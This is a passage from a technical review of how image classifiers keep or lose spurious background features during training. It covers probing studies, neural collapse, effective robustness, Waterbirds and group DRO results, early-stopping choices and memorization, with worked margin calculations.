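The untrained networks already held a lot of information. Probes could read colour perfectly from an untrained ResNet-50 and from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. Shape was harder to read, and texture was the hardest. For the letters, accuracy for both features was above 60% at the same layer of AlexNet and about 25% in ResNet-50, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

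Training made the target feature easier to read, unless the probe already read it perfectly in the untrained network. Irrelevant features became harder to read than before training, but the probe's accuracy stayed above chance, which was 14.3% for the coloured shapes and 4.3% for the letters. In AlexNet, irrelevant features also became harder to read from one layer to the next. Some of what a probe finds in a trained network was thus present before training.

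This is compatible with the theory of feature contamination, in which neurons absorb a background typical of the training images. A neuron can absorb what the backgrounds have in common even as the network loses information about how they differ. The probes measured only differences, such as whether a shape was red or blue.

The image experiments compare only two points in time. Hermann and Lampinen trained for 90 epochs and kept the version with the highest validation accuracy, so the results describe ordinary training, not over-training. They tracked a network over time in a separate task with binary inputs, where an easy feature matched the label 65% of the time and a harder one 90%. Before training, a probe could decode the easy feature with about 75% accuracy, where chance was 50%. The probe's accuracy rose sharply at first, then declined as the network learned the harder feature, but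 stayed above chance.

### When an irrelevant feature goes with the label

Hermann and Lampinen also made an irrelevant feature correlate with the target. For example, triangles might be red in half the images that contained them. Training suppressed the correlated feature by roughly the same amount at most levels of correlation. The correlated feature became slightly easier to read than in an untrained network only when the two features matched 90% of the time.

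When two features both predicted the label perfectly, the networks relied more on the one that was easier to read before training. They used colour more than shape, and shape more than texture. The other feature sometimes became harder to read than in an untrained network. Training can therefore suppress useful features as well as irrelevant ones.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, followed a spurious feature for much longer. Their examples are lists of numbers that are each +1 or −1. In one task, the relevant feature is the product of ten of these numbers and always equals the label. The spurious feature is the product of four others and equals the label in a fraction λ of the examples. It is much easier to learn than the relevant feature. Every training step uses new examples.

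With λ at 0.9, the network learned the spurious feature first and the relevant one later. A new last layer could still decode the spurious feature long after the network had learned the relevant one, even when training included regularization. With λ at about 0.6, the spurious feature became harder to decode as the network learned the relevant one.

A strong correlation also delays the relevant feature. Qiu and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that once a network makes the best possible use of the spurious feature, updates to the relevant feature shrink by a factor of

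4λ(1 − λ)

compared with training without the correlation. The factor is 0.96 at 60% agreement, 0.36 at 90% and 0.04 at 99%. The network still learned the relevant feature eventually, even at 99%.

### Separate neurons for each feature

Qiu and colleagues tracked individual neurons in these tasks and found that they had split into two groups. Some neurons put most of their weight on the spurious feature's inputs early in training and kept it there. Others, which had put little or no weight on those inputs from the start, gradually learned the relevant feature.

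The last layer continued to use both groups of neurons, so the network still relied on the spurious feature it had retained. In the task with products, the layer's average weight was 1.53 for the relevant neurons and 0.97 for the spurious ones. Retraining the last layer on examples without the correlation lowered the average weight for the spurious neurons to 0.01.

Qiu and colleagues report a similar division in image networks, but their evidence is weaker. For Waterbirds, they retrained the last layer once to classify the bird and once to classify the background, then counted the neurons that received large weights. The bird layer had 135, the background layer had 72, and 6 were in both. However, two random selections of those sizes from the 1,622 neurons active before retraining would also share about 6, since 135 × 72 ÷ 1,622 = 6.0. For a set of celebrity portraits, the overlap was 12,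 compared with about 14 expected by chance. We would expect overlaps this small even if training had done nothing to separate the features.

### How much of a spurious feature is worth keeping?

The loss function shows why a spurious feature can persist after the network has learned the relevant one. Suppose the relevant feature always adds c to the score of the correct label. The spurious feature adds s when it agrees with the label and subtracts s when it doesn't. Qiu and colleagues call c and s margins. Up to a constant factor, the average loss is

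loss = −λ log φ(c + s) − (1 − λ) log φ(c − s)

where φ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns a score into a probability. For a fixed c, the loss is lowest when its slope with respect to s is zero, which gives

λ / (1 + e^(c + s)) = (1 − λ) / (1 + e^(c − s))

The left side is how strongly the examples where the spurious feature agrees with the label push s up, and the right side is how strongly the exceptions push it down.

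If the network has not learned the relevant feature, c is 0 and the solution is the log-odds, s = log(λ/(1 − λ)), which equals 2.20 at 90% agreement. When c is large, the 1 in each denominator is negligible and e^c cancels from both sides, leaving e^(2s) = λ/(1 − λ). In that case s is half the log-odds, or 1.10. The table shows the best spurious margin for several cases.

| Relevant margin c | 60% agreement | 90% agreement | 99% agreement |
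|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 2.20 | 4.60 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 1.57 | 3.65 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 1.16 | 2.54 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 2.30 |

The text of *Complexity Matters* gives a different limit, in which the best spurious margin goes to zero as the relevant margin goes to infinity. That doesn't follow from the loss. At 90% agreement, the spurious margin never falls below 1.10. Its share of the total margin does go to zero, and is 28% when c = 3 and 10% when c = 10.

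In practice, s may stay higher, because the push to reduce it from 2.20 to about 1.10 weakens as the network becomes more confident. With s still at 2.20, the push is about 700 times weaker at c = 10 than at c = 3. A network that becomes confident quickly could therefore keep most of its original spurious margin for a very long time.

The remaining margin matters most for unclear objects, like the faint bird in the worked example. With c = 3 and s = 1.16, a misleading background makes the classifier mislabel an object that provides only a third of the usual evidence.

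The calculation assumes that each feature contributes the same amount on every example and that s is always at its best value. It also doesn't explain why the spurious feature became harder to read at 60% agreement. The best margin falls by half at every level of agreement, so the loss alone would leave a small spurious contribution at 60%. The fading must therefore depend on how the hidden layer changes.

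### When training images of one class become identical

Many networks continue training long after they label every training image correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied this period in three types of network on seven image collections, training for 300 or 350 epochs. They found four changes, which they call neural collapse:

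- The last-layer representations of training images in the same class converge to a single point, the class mean.
- The class means move to equal distances from one another, as far apart as possible for their size.
- The weights of the final classifier line up with the class means.
- The classifier comes to choose whichever class mean is nearest.

If the collapse were complete, training images of a cow on grass and a cow on sand would have the same representation in the last layer. A probe on that layer could not tell the backgrounds apart, however strongly cows and grass were correlated in the training set. Very long training would then have removed every irrelevant feature from the last layer, at least for the training images.

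In practice, collapse is only approximate, and researchers measure it by dividing the variation within classes by the variation between them. This ratio can approach zero while an irrelevant feature keeps a fixed effect. In the margin example with 90% agreement, if we treat the score as the representation, the ratio falls from 0.03 at c = 3 to 0.004 at c = 10. It falls because the classes move apart, while the effect of the spurious feature hardly changes and still moves the score by about 1.1 in either direction. A linear probe can magnify a small difference, so it might still recover the background from a nearly collapsed layer.

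### Does collapse extend to new images?

Papyan and colleagues measured within-class variation on training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) repeated the measurement on new images from the same source. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, within-class variation collapsed on the training images but not on the new ones.

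They also explain why new images can't, in general, all collapse to the correct class mean. Training images collapse however few of them there are. If new images did the same, a network trained on ten pictures would place every other picture at its correct class mean, and its representation would give a perfect classifier. A weaker form of collapse, in which every new image lands on some class mean but not necessarily the right one, is possible in principle, but it didn't occur in their experiments either.

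When networks were trained on more images, new images clustered more tightly around their class means, but the training images clustered less tightly. Tight clustering of the training images is therefore a poor guide to how a network represents new images.

Collapse can still affect what information the representation holds about new images. Hui and colleagues found that networks with more collapse sometimes had worse last-layer features for a different task. This suggests that training had removed information the original labels didn't require, which includes irrelevant features but also features that another task might need.

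Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, measure how far apart the classes are before training, after training and when the style of the images changes. They multiply each weight in a layer by the activation it receives, and call the connection significant if the product exceeds a threshold based on the neuron's total input. For each class, they record how often each connection is significant. The distance between two classes is the KL divergence between these frequencies, which is zero when the frequencies are identical. They also calculate each class's entropy, which is higher when the significant connections vary more between images of the class.

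They applied this to three networks trained on ImageNet, using pictures from ImageNet and from ImageNet-R, a set of stylized pictures of the same kinds of object.

| Network | Class distance, untrained | Class distance, trained | Class distance, trained, new styles | Entropy, untrained | Entropy, trained | Entropy, trained, new styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.008 | 0.365 | 0.064 | 0.043 | 0.299 | 0.265 |
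| ResNet-50 | 0.009 | 0.227 | 0.078 | 0.034 | 0.458 | 0.577 |
| Vision transformer | 0.000 | 0.121 | 0.034 | 0.000 | 0.155 | 0.191 |

Training moved the classes much further apart, but only 17% to 34% of that distance remained in the new styles. Khaitan and Banerjee write that class entropy decreased markedly, but their figures show that it increased in all three networks. By this measure, images of the same class became less alike in the connections they used, even though the classes became easier to distinguish.

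Khaitan and Banerjee also trained an InceptionV3 on ImageNet with randomly shuffled labels, which it could fit only by memorizing the images. The distance between its classes was 0.012, almost the same as in an untrained network, so fitting the training images doesn't by itself separate the classes.

These results are consistent with collapse failing on new images, but they don't test this directly because the method measures connections instead of the representation itself. When Khaitan and Banerjee compared activations directly, the results were inconsistent, and an untrained network sometimes separated the classes better than a trained one. A change of style also alters both the object and its surroundings, so the drop in distance could come from objects being less recognizable rather than from irrelevant features.

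### What determines whether a feature fades

Irrelevant features faded in some experiments and persisted in others. An irrelevant feature tends to fade if it has little correlation with the label and the network can learn something better. It fades most in the later layers and while the network is learning the relevant feature, so fading doesn't require a separate period of long training. A spurious feature tends to persist if it is easy to learn and agrees with the label most of the time. Qiu and colleagues found that the spurious feature faded when it agreed with the label about 60% of the time and persisted at 90%. Hermann and Lampinen's networks also changed from suppressing a correlated feature to slightly enhancing it at about 90%. The threshold probably depends on how much easier the spurious feature is to learn than the relevant one.

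The network either starts with the irrelevant features that many images share or learns them early. Further training usually weakens them or reduces their share of the score, so over-training is not usually the source of the problem. Details of individual images are an exception, since the déjà vu experiments found that self-supervised networks memorized more of them over hundreds of epochs.

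## Does longer training make classifiers less accurate in new contexts?

Even if most irrelevant features fade during training, small changes in how a network uses the remaining ones could make it less accurate in new contexts. The direct test is to measure the same classifier's accuracy in a new context (its shifted accuracy) at several points in training.

Such a test can have three results. Shifted accuracy may fall while accuracy on familiar images holds steady or rises. It may rise, but by less than the improvement on familiar images predicts, so that effective robustness declines. Or the two accuracies may move together. Only the first result means that more training made the classifier worse in new places. In the second, the classifier still improves there, but part of its gain on familiar images doesn't carry over.

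### Robustness that appears and then disappears

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, measured both accuracies after every epoch. They took six networks pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. The shifted images came from CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs whose makers followed the original collection procedure as closely as they could. They also fine-tuned larger networks, pre-trained on up to 300 million pictures, on ImageNet. For these, the shifted images came from ObjectNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNetV2, whose makers likewise repeated ImageNet's collection procedure.

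Effective robustness rose during fine-tuning, then declined as training converged. It vanished on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, but some remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Networks trained from random weights had no significant effective robustness at any point.

Both accuracies kept rising while effective robustness disappeared. This is possible because the predicted accuracy rises too. For CIFAR-10, the line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted to ordinary classifiers is

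logit(predicted accuracy on CIFAR-10.1) = 0.83 × logit(accuracy on CIFAR-10) − 0.47

where logit(a) = log(a/(1 − a)). It predicts 79.5% on the new photographs for a classifier with 90% on the familiar ones, and 87.8% for a classifier with 95%. Suppose a network scores 84% on the new photographs when it reaches 90% on the familiar ones, and 88% when it reaches 95%. Its shifted accuracy has risen by 4 points, but its effective robustness has dropped from 4.5 points to 0.2.

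A change in how the last layer weights existing features is enough to reduce effective robustness, which counts against the common claim that overly precise representations cause the decline. When Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned the larger pre-trained networks, they trained only the last layer, so the representation could not change, but effective robustness still rose and fell. On CIFAR-10, training the whole network and training only the last layer gave similar curves.

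Forgetting the earlier training does not fully explain the loss of effective robustness during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning kept that accuracy at 63%, but the network retained no more effective robustness than it did without them. Two other remedies, keeping the ImageNet labels and changing the difficulty of the training pictures over time, also failed.

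None of the four test sets isolates the effect of the background. CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 contain the same kind of photograph as the originals, ObjectNet combines unusual backgrounds with unusual angles, and ImageNet-R changes the style. Andreassen and colleagues looked through 237 pictures that their best network classified correctly near its peak but all the ordinary classifiers got wrong. They saw no pattern, so nothing suggests that the pictures mainly showed objects in odd places.

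### Shifted accuracy that keeps pace

In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 231 models using seven methods, ranging from training only the last layer to training the whole network. All the models started from a vision transformer pre-trained on 14 million images. To test performance in new contexts, they used DomainNet, a collection that shows the same kinds of object in six styles, including photographs, clip art and sketches. They trained each model on one style and tested it on the others at intervals from the first few hundred training steps to beyond 30,000.

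Accuracy on unfamiliar styles rose along with accuracy on familiar ones, then levelled off at a lower value. Both declined slightly after convergence, which Li and colleagues attribute to ordinary overfitting. The choice of method mattered more than the extra training steps. At its best point, full fine-tuning averaged 73% on unfamiliar styles, and training only the last layer averaged 61%.

The same paper does report a steep rise and fall, but in adversarial robustness (resistance to tiny pixel changes designed to cause errors), not in robustness to a change of place. On one collection of object photographs, adversarial robustness peaked at about 25% around step 400 and dropped to about 10% by convergence.

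Li and colleagues' finding that shifted accuracy keeps pace is compatible with Andreassen and colleagues' finding that robustness disappears, because Li and colleagues plotted accuracies without comparing them with a line fitted to other classifiers. The network in the CIFAR-10 example would have seemed to keep pace in such a plot, since its accuracy rose from 90% to 95% on familiar photographs and from 84% to 88% on new ones. The small decline after convergence also fits a line of this kind, which predicts lower shifted accuracy whenever familiar accuracy drops. Neither group found a large fall in shifted accuracy, but DomainNet is not a clean test of context either, because it changes the style of the object as well as its surroundings.

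### More epochs on changed backgrounds

The Waterbirds dataset isolates the background. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, where they compared a ResNet-50 trained to convergence with one trained the same way for a few epochs. They made this comparison with both ordinary training and group DRO, which needs a background label for every training picture and concentrates on the combination of bird and background with the highest loss. The table gives accuracy in percent.

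| Training | Familiar mix, new pictures | Worst group, training pictures | Worst group, new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, stopped early | 93.8 | 7.1 | 6.7 |
| Ordinary, to convergence | 97.3 | 100.0 | 60.0 |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
| Group DRO, to convergence | 97.4 | 100.0 | 76.9 |

With ordinary training, the longer run raised accuracy on the worst group, birds on the wrong background, by 53 points. The network that stopped early got nearly all of these birds wrong even in training, because it had learned the background and had not yet begun to fit the exceptions. The gap between accuracy on training pictures and on new pictures in this group grew from 0.4 points to 40. By this usual measure, the network was overfitting far more at the end, even though it was far better at recognizing these birds.

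Longer training had the opposite effect with group DRO, lowering worst-group accuracy by 9 points while raising accuracy on the familiar mix by 4. Over-training did harm the classifier in unusual contexts here, with a method that already gave the exceptions extra weight. The same reversal is stronger in a collection of celebrity portraits in which hair colour is correlated with gender. Longer training raised worst-group accuracy there from 25.0% to 41.1% with the ordinary method, but lowered it from 88.3% to 41.1% with group DRO.

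These comparisons cover only two points in training, so accuracy could have peaked between them. In a larger comparison, *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 19 kinds of network that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with related recipes of 100, 300 and 600 epochs. It measured "object focus", a score based on the loss of accuracy when the background is replaced with one from another class, where 1 means that the background makes no difference. Longer training had no visible effect on reliance on the background, with scores of 0.91, 0.93 and 0.92 for the three lengths, against 0.92 for the same networks with standard training.

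Hesse and colleagues conclude that longer training impedes robustness to new styles, such as sketches and silhouettes, but their averages suggest a different cause. Accuracy on the new styles, as a share of ordinary accuracy, was 0.52 with standard training and 0.27, 0.30 and 0.31 with the recipes of 100, 300 and 600 epochs. The longest of the three recipes did best, so the drop from standard training probably comes from something else the recipes have in common. The recipes also differ in more than the number of epochs, so this is weaker evidence than repeated tests of a single network during training would provide.

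*Who Needs Labels?* (2026) tracks how a network handles real changes of place as it trains on iWildCam, a large collection of camera-trap pictures. The network, trained from scratch for 300 epochs, reached 93% accuracy on its training pictures. Its F1 score, which combines how many of a species' pictures the network finds with how often it is right when it names that species, levelled off near 10% at new sites after roughly 100 epochs. At familiar sites, the score kept rising slowly and ended at 29%. The last 200 epochs therefore brought almost no improvement at new sites, but did no visible harm there either. New sites can also differ in lighting and camera angle, as in the earlier camera-trap experiments by Beery and colleagues.

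### Why more training can help

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, explain why a classifier might need a long time to stop relying on a misleading background. They study tasks that should be easy. In the simplest one, the relevant feature always equals the label, +1 or −1, and the background equals the label in a fraction p of the pictures. The linear classifier that separates the two classes by the widest margin gives the background no weight, and gradient descent tends towards that solution.

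Longer training reduces the classifier's reliance on the background, but very slowly. At the start, every picture has about the same loss, so all pictures affect the first steps about equally. Together they push the relevant feature's weight up with a strength of 1 and the background's weight up with a strength of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, where p is the share of pictures whose background matches the label. When p is 0.9, the background's weight is pushed up with a strength of 0.8, so the classifier starts relying on the background immediately. Only the pictures with mismatched backgrounds can push that weight back down, and by the time they outweigh the rest, the losses are small and so are the updates. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the ratio of the background's contribution to the relevant feature's shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t, where t is training time, and that it shrinks more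 slowly when the correlation between background and label is stronger.

For this simplest task the training equations have an exact solution if the loss is e^(−score of the correct label), which behaves much like cross-entropy once most answers are right. With p = 0.9 and both weights starting at zero, the solution gives these values:

| Training time t | Relevant weight | Background weight | Background as a share of relevant |
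|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.92 | 46% |
| 100 | 4.1 | 1.08 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 8.7 | 1.10 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 13.3 | 1.10 | 8% |

The last column is also the share of its usual evidence that an object must provide to outweigh a misleading background. Longer training lowers this share, so the classifier gets more unclear objects right, but only because the relevant weight keeps growing. The background weight never comes back down and settles at half the log-odds of the correlation, the same limit as in the calculation of margins for a confident network.

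To see whether this slowness affects neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each training picture, one in which an added spurious feature agreed with the label and one in which it disagreed. They repeated the agreeing copies until there were ten for every disagreeing one. Repeats add no new picture to fit, so they don't change which classifier has the widest margin. Networks trained with the repeats were still more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature, on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 pictures with a coloured line, so the imbalance must have affected how training proceeded.

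There is a second mechanism that no amount of training removes. In real collections, fitting more pictures requires larger weights. Let W_all be the size of the weights a linear classifier needs to fit every picture from the object alone, and W_min the size it needs to fit only the exceptions. If W_min is much smaller, the classifier can keep its weights small by using the background for the majority and the object for the exceptions. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the widest-margin classifier then gives the background a weight of at least

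1 − 2√(W_min / W_all)

which is 0.5 when W_all is sixteen times W_min. The pictures closest to the boundary have a score of 1, and reversing the background subtracts twice its weight, so a weight of 0.5 takes away their whole margin. Their name for this difference in size is geometric skew. Where it is large, the classifier still relies on the background after unlimited training.

### Larger models and memorized exceptions

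Model size may also matter, because a larger model can fit the exceptions without learning the object. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, varied model size and gave rare combinations extra weight in the loss, so that each combination counted equally. For Waterbirds, they passed the pictures through a fixed ResNet-18 and trained a simple classifier on between 1 and 10,000 random features computed from its outputs. The lowest worst-group test error was 26.6%, with only 90 features. That model still misclassified 17.7% of the worst group in training. Models large enough to fit every training picture had a worst-group test error of 42.4% or more, although their average error was lower.

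On the portraits, where the width of the whole network varied, worst-group error rose from 25.6% for the narrowest network to over 60% for wide ones. Without the extra weight on rare combinations, it was high at every size.

Sagawa and colleagues explain this by counting how many pictures each strategy leaves to memorize. Suppose 950 of 1,000 training pictures have the usual background, and the bird is too unclear to identify in one picture out of ten. A model that relies on the background must memorize the 50 exceptions, while one that relies on the bird must memorize about 100 unclear pictures. Memorizing requires large weights, and training favours small ones, so a model big enough to memorize relies on the background. If the researchers keep only 50 of the pictures with the usual background, the background strategy still leaves 50 to memorize, but the bird strategy leaves only 10. In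 the experiments, larger models did better on the worst group after the data was cut in this way, even though less than 5% of the Waterbirds pictures remained.

Memorization alone was not harmful. In simulations, larger models had better worst-group accuracy than smaller ones when the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise. They also did better when the exceptions were as common as the usual cases.

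These experiments varied the size of the model, not the length of training, but part of the theory applies to both. If a linear model can fit every picture, gradient descent eventually reaches the same widest-margin solution whether or not rare pictures are given more weight, so the extra weight affects the model only for a limited time. This probably helps to explain why group DRO did well on Waterbirds when training stopped early but lost much of its advantage by convergence. Group DRO concentrates on the group with the highest loss, which has little effect once every picture has almost no loss.

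### Fitting the training domains too closely

One would most expect over-training to do damage on small datasets. In *SWAD*, Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021) used benchmarks that divide pictures into domains, such as styles or camera sites, and hold one domain back for testing. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on PACS, which has about 10,000 photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The network reached its best accuracy on validation pictures from the training domains in fewer than six epochs. On small datasets like this one, the validation loss then began to rise, and accuracy fluctuated from one check to the next.

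Cha and colleagues' method averages the network's weights over many training steps, starting when the validation loss stops improving and ending when it has clearly risen. Across five benchmarks, the method's average accuracy in the unseen domain was 66.9%, compared with 63.3% in earlier published results for ordinary training and 64.2% when they reran ordinary training themselves.

Avoiding the last part of training accounts for less than half of that gain. When the averaging continued to the final step, accuracy stayed at 87.1% on PACS and dropped from 78.9% to 77.6% on VLCS, a set of photographs from four collections. Leaving out the overfitted steps therefore added about half a point on average. The customary training was too short for DomainNet, which has nearly 600,000 pictures. Tripling the number of steps raised the accuracy of ordinary training on unseen domains from 40.9% to 44.0%.

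PACS and DomainNet change style along with context, and VLCS also varies with the habits of different photographers. The paper's purest test of background is the Background Challenge, a hard set of ImageNet objects on misleading backgrounds. Averaging raised accuracy there from 8.7% to 11.8%, while ordinary ImageNet accuracy rose by only half a percentage point. This shows that a classifier can become less dependent on backgrounds with almost no change in ordinary accuracy, but not that late training had made the original classifier worse, because averaging produces a network that ordinary training never passes through.

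The start of training can matter as much as the end. Liu and Gurevych (2024), in *Early Period of Training Impacts Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, began by training only the last layers of a network and released the earlier ones, a block at a time, at fixed intervals. With the best interval, shifted accuracy was 2.7 points higher on DomainNet and 4.3 points higher on Office-Home, a collection of household and office objects in several styles. If the intervals were too long, both familiar and shifted accuracy suffered. Those gains are upper limits, since one has to see the shifted results to pick the best interval. A rule that used only measurements from training still raised DomainNet accuracy from 35.3% to 37.9%. (Li and colleagues report much higher figures for the same collection, so the two groups probably scored it differently.)

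Liu and Gurevych suggest that releasing layers gradually keeps the first updates closer to those the whole training set would produce, which stops the network from fixing on spurious features in individual batches. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds also improved, which fits this explanation, but most of their other tests involve style or image quality. A network trained from scratch on clean handwritten digits improved from 33% to 54% accuracy on corrupted ones. If early steps have such lasting effects, two networks trained for the same number of epochs can differ considerably in new contexts, and stopping one sooner wouldn't necessarily undo what it learned early.

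### When to stop

On Waterbirds, early stopping, the standard remedy for over-training, made ordinary training much worse because it ended training when the network had learned the background and little else. Stopping early helps in a new context if the late steps mostly fit noise, as with the greenery in the linear example, or if the training method has already corrected for the spurious feature. The number of epochs is not enough to choose a stopping point without knowing which situation applies.

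Researchers normally decide when to stop training by checking accuracy on a validation set held back from the training collection. This measures accuracy only on the familiar mix of images, so it can lead them to choose the less robust network. On the portraits, group DRO scored 94.7% on the familiar mix after full training and 91.8% when stopped early. Researchers using that score would choose the fully trained network, although its worst-group accuracy was 41.1%, compared with 88.3% for the network stopped early. With ordinary training on Waterbirds, they would have chosen the better network, since familiar and worst-group accuracy rose together.

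*Don't stop me now* (2026) emphasizes that the validation criterion effectively determines which version of a network researchers keep, and that the training loss may not match the measure they care about. Suppose a network first gets seven out of ten validation pictures right, assigning the correct label a probability of 0.8 on those seven and 0.4 on the other three. Later it gets eight right, assigning the correct label a probability of 0.99 on those eight and 0.01 on the other two. Accuracy has risen from 70% to 80%, but the average cross-entropy loss has more than doubled, from 0.43 to 0.93. Researchers would keep the earlier network if they stopped by loss and the later one if they stopped by accuracy. Both measures use familiar pictures, so neither shows how well the network handles a new background.

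Stopping training when effective robustness peaks is also a poor rule. In the experiments of Andreassen and colleagues, it would have meant lower accuracy on both familiar and shifted images. Users want high accuracy in the new context, and researchers can select for that by measuring it during training. Beery and colleagues did this with images from a camera site that supplied no training pictures. When the backgrounds are known, researchers can track worst-group accuracy on a validation set with background labels. In Bayat and colleagues' ordinary training on Waterbirds, choosing the model version this way raised worst-group accuracy by about 6 points.

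Such a set must stay separate from the final test, or choosing a version will make the result look better than it is. It also covers only the contexts someone thought to include. A network that does best at one unfamiliar camera site may not do best at the next, particularly when accuracy fluctuates between checks, as it did on PACS. Averaging the weights over a stretch of training makes the result depend less on any single stopping point.

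## When does keeping more features help?

Deciding which features a classifier should keep, like choosing when to stop training it, requires a guess about where people will use it. A network that discards everything its current task doesn't need may lack features that a later task or setting requires. This is one of several reasons to doubt that a good classifier keeps as little as possible.

### Features for a later use

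Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, argue that ordinary training leaves a network with too few features. Training tends to keep a feature only if it improves the predictions the network can already make from its other features. Suppose a network can recognize a bird equally well by its beak or its feet. Once it uses the beak, the feet add nothing, although they would help with photographs that hide the beak.

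To test this, they trained up to ten copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed, which affects things like the starting weights. They then joined the copies' representations end to end and trained a linear classifier on the combined representation. The table gives percent accuracy on ImageNet and two other tasks, naming species and sorting small photographs into 100 classes.

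| Network | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet | Species | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 75.6 | 37.9 | 73.2 |
| One ResNet-50, four times as wide | 375 | 78.5 | 38.7 | 74.8 |
| Four ResNet-50s trained as one network | 94 | 75.6 | 41.9 | 74.1 |
| Four ResNet-50s trained separately | 94 | 78.2 | 46.6 | 78.2 |
| Ten ResNet-50s trained separately | 235 | 78.4 | 49.7 | 79.6 |

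The wide network matched the ten separate networks on ImageNet but was 11 points worse at identifying species. Separate training runs therefore find different features, which add little on the original task but help a lot on a new one.

Regularization can remove such features. When Zhang and Bottou trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, weight decay raised its accuracy from 91.4% to 94.9%. But the accuracy of a linear classifier that used the same representation for the 100-class task fell from 49.7% to 29.2%. When they transferred from 100 classes to ten instead, weight decay lowered accuracy by only 3 points.

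These tests change the labels instead of the context, and the final classifier trains on examples of the new task. Testing on tumour images from a new hospital is closer to a change of context. Starting from the joined representations of 20 networks raised accuracy on these images from 66.6% to 76.5%, without any training images from that hospital. The results also varied less between repetitions, by about 0.5 points instead of 10, so part of the gain may come from averaging out the chance errors of single networks.

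### Discarding too much

A classifier can also ignore changes that matter. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call a network excessively invariant if its output stays the same when the picture changes enough to need a different label.

Jacobsen and colleagues used an invertible network to show how much an image can change without affecting a classifier's output. An invertible network loses no information, so it can run backwards from its final numbers to a picture. For ImageNet, 1,000 of those numbers are the class scores, and only they determine the predicted class. The researchers combined the scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes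 as the first. A similar attack worked on an ordinary ResNet-152.

They attribute this partly to the cross-entropy loss, which rewards scores that predict the label but doesn't require them to reflect every feature relevant to it. To fix this, they add a second classifier trained to predict the label from the ignored numbers. The network is penalized when this classifier succeeds, which pushes information about the label into the scores.

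The attack uses artificial pictures, so we can't infer from it how often the problem occurs in photographs from a new place. The invertible network failed because it relied too little on relevant features. It already kept every feature by design, so retaining more would not have helped.

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, found a related failure when they pasted ImageNet objects onto backgrounds associated with other classes. In some of the pictures that a vision transformer misclassified, many patches still indicated the correct object, but the model's final answer was different. They raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points by using this patch-level evidence to re-rank the answers, but they measured the gain on the same pictures they had analysed.

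### Rare cases

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a classifier must memorize some training pictures to be as accurate as possible. A class such as "bird" is a mixture of many subpopulations, including different species, viewpoints and surroundings. Many of these subpopulations are so rare that the training set has only one example of each. If the classifier can't infer that example's label from the other pictures, it must memorize the label to have a good chance of classifying similar pictures correctly later.

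Some single examples are useless, because they have the wrong label or come from a subpopulation so rare that it will probably never appear again. But no training method can tell from one example whether it is useful, so the classifier has to memorize both kinds. Feldman measures memorization of a training picture as

P(correct label after training with the picture) − P(correct label after training without it)

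To illustrate how not memorizing increases error, Feldman considers 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulations. A classifier that doesn't fit these examples well has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the lowest possible.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory by training 2,000 networks on random selections of 70% of ImageNet. About 32% of the training pictures had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing those pictures lowered test accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. The difference is small, but they also found 1,298 test pictures, 2.6% of the test set, that each depended on a single memorized training picture. Training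 on that picture raised the chance of a correct answer by at least 15 points. In most cases, the two pictures were visibly similar.

Both the theory and the experiment concern familiar data. In a new place, a memorized picture of a rare bird will help only if the network has linked the label to the bird and not to the branch it sat on. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare cases can help a network handle new combinations of features, which would make it useful in new contexts. But memorizing exceptions can also let a network keep relying on a shortcut, as Bayat and colleagues showed with cows and camels. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes it as unclear how far theoretical results on the need for memorization extend to more typical datasets.

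### When the surroundings are evidence

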